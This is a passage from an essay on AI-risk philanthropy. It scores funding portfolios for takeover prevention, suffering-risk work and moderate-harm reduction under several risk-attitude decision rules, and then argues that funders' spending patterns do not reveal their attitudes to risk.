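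The two single-purpose portfolios keep the scores of the matching teams. Macroscopic's money moves 0.5 points from the damaged future to the flourishing one and 0.133 points from astronomical suffering to extinction, so its scores are:

- expected value: (0.005 × 40) + (0.00133 × 100) = 0.33;
- risk-weighted gain with the squared function: (0.991333² − 0.99²) × 100 + (0.505² − 0.5²) × 40 = 0.47;
- squared function applied to the difference made: (0.00633² × 40) + (0.00133² × 60) = 0.002;
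- lowest expected gain: a third of 0.40, plus nothing from suffering prevention, or 0.13;
- largest regret: 2.01 − 0.13 = 1.88.

| Rule | AI safety programme | Macroscopic | Wellbeing call | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.60 | AI safety programme |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | 1.26 | 0.47 | 0.61 | AI safety programme |
| Risk-weighted difference made | −0.015 | 0.002 | 0.009 | Wellbeing call |
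| Lowest expected gain | −0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 | Wellbeing call |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1.20 | 1.88 | 1.61 | AI safety programme |
| Change in the chance of astronomical suffering (points) | +0.011 | −0.133 | 0 | Macroscopic |

Plain maximin again ranks all three equally.

The AI safety programme ranks first by expected value on the assumption that ten million pounds cuts extinction risk by a whole point. To stay first, it needs a cut of at least about 0.75 points, or 0.48 points with the squared function. A risk-averse funder can therefore be more pessimistic about what alignment research achieves and still rank the programme first. The programme's low regret depends on the upper end of an invented range.

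The wellbeing call scores highest on the difference made because its assumed chance of success is the highest. Removing the takeover work's small chance of harm would raise the AI safety programme's score from −0.015 to 0.007, still below the wellbeing call's 0.009. The wellbeing call's lowest expected gain depends on a stronger assumption, that its money is sure to do some good. A programme about AI and health in poor countries may well do some good, but nobody has measured whether it affects the long-run future.

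Macroscopic's result depends on the sorting. If its work on AI welfare has no effect on the chance of astronomical suffering, it still ranks first in the last row, but by half the margin. It also ranks first by expected value once the utility of astronomical suffering falls below about −426, compared with −386 for a portfolio devoted entirely to suffering prevention.

Constant returns are the least realistic assumption here, given how much funding takeover prevention already receives. Under the square-root curve, the ideal shares are 62% for takeover prevention, 34% for moderate-harm reduction and 4% for suffering prevention. Takeover prevention should therefore get about 1.8 times as much as moderate-harm reduction and 16 times as much as suffering prevention. If its funding already exceeds those ratios, the next pound does more good on another agenda.

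Takeover and other catastrophes get at least $1,064 million. If all of Macroscopic's $100 million counts as s-risk funding, and no other funder's money does, the ratio of catastrophe funding to s-risk funding is about 11, and the next pound should go to takeover prevention. If two thirds of it counts, the ratio is 16 and the choice is almost a tie. If only a third counts, the ratio is 32 and suffering prevention is clearly better. With the squared risk function, the threshold falls from 16 to about 10, and the next pound should go to suffering prevention in all three cases. Under these assumptions, how one funder's grants are classified affects the choice as much as a substantial difference in risk aversion.

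The ratio of at least 35 for moderate-harm reduction, which makes it look even more neglected, is misleading because the total leaves out governments, universities and the companies' own product teams, which all work on bias, fraud and bad advice. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe AI ethics as a separate field with its own academics, organisations and industry jobs. A funder would need to count that spending before concluding that work on moderate harms is underfunded.

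### Why spending does not reveal a risk attitude

We can't conclude from these figures that Coefficient Giving is neutral about risk or that Macroscopic is averse to it, because funders with different attitudes toward risk can divide their money the same way if they also disagree about how effective the work is. In the running example with diminishing returns, a funder using the squared risk function divides the money roughly 75%, 17% and 7%. A risk-neutral funder would choose the same division if it believed that the takeover team cuts extinction risk by about 1.6 points instead of 1, and that the suffering team is twice as effective as assumed.

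Beliefs explain some of the real spending. Coefficient Giving says its AI work is urgent partly because of signs that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. A risk-averse funder who shared that forecast might spend the same way.

Values matter too, and in this field they are especially hard to separate from risk attitudes. Campos and Schiff trace the field's culture to utilitarianism, transhumanism and a taste for calculation. People with that background may fund work to prevent extinction because they place enormous value on future generations. Macroscopic's interest in AI welfare could likewise come from believing that AI systems may be able to suffer, or from giving suffering special moral weight, without any particular dread of bad outcomes.

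Portfolios also depend on who is available to do the work. Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main obstacle to expanding its impact. The Center on Long-Term Risk lost its executive director and its research director in 2025, and planned to use its $400,000 mostly to hire three to five people, including a community coordinator, and to pay for computing power. An organisation of that size couldn't usefully spend $160 million next year, however much a donor feared astronomical suffering. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had other work they considered more valuable, and the grants that most excited them often created legal trouble for the charity that hosted the fund, so the fund's decline isn't evidence of caution.

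Funders also react to one another. Coefficient Giving is expanding partly to prepare the field for a wave of new donors, and *Closing the LTFF* notes that other grantmakers now run large programmes in areas where the fund was once one of few funders. There are fewer independent sources of money than funders. Moskovitz, who with Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. A small donor who gives only to s-risk work may simply be correcting what looks like an imbalance in that couple's giving.

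A better way to learn a funder's attitude to risk is to ask about choices in which the beliefs and values are fixed. For example, a funder could say how high the chance of saving 1,000 people would have to be for them to give up saving ten for certain. Coefficient Giving's staff could answer that question, but no one could work out the answer from the organization's accounts.
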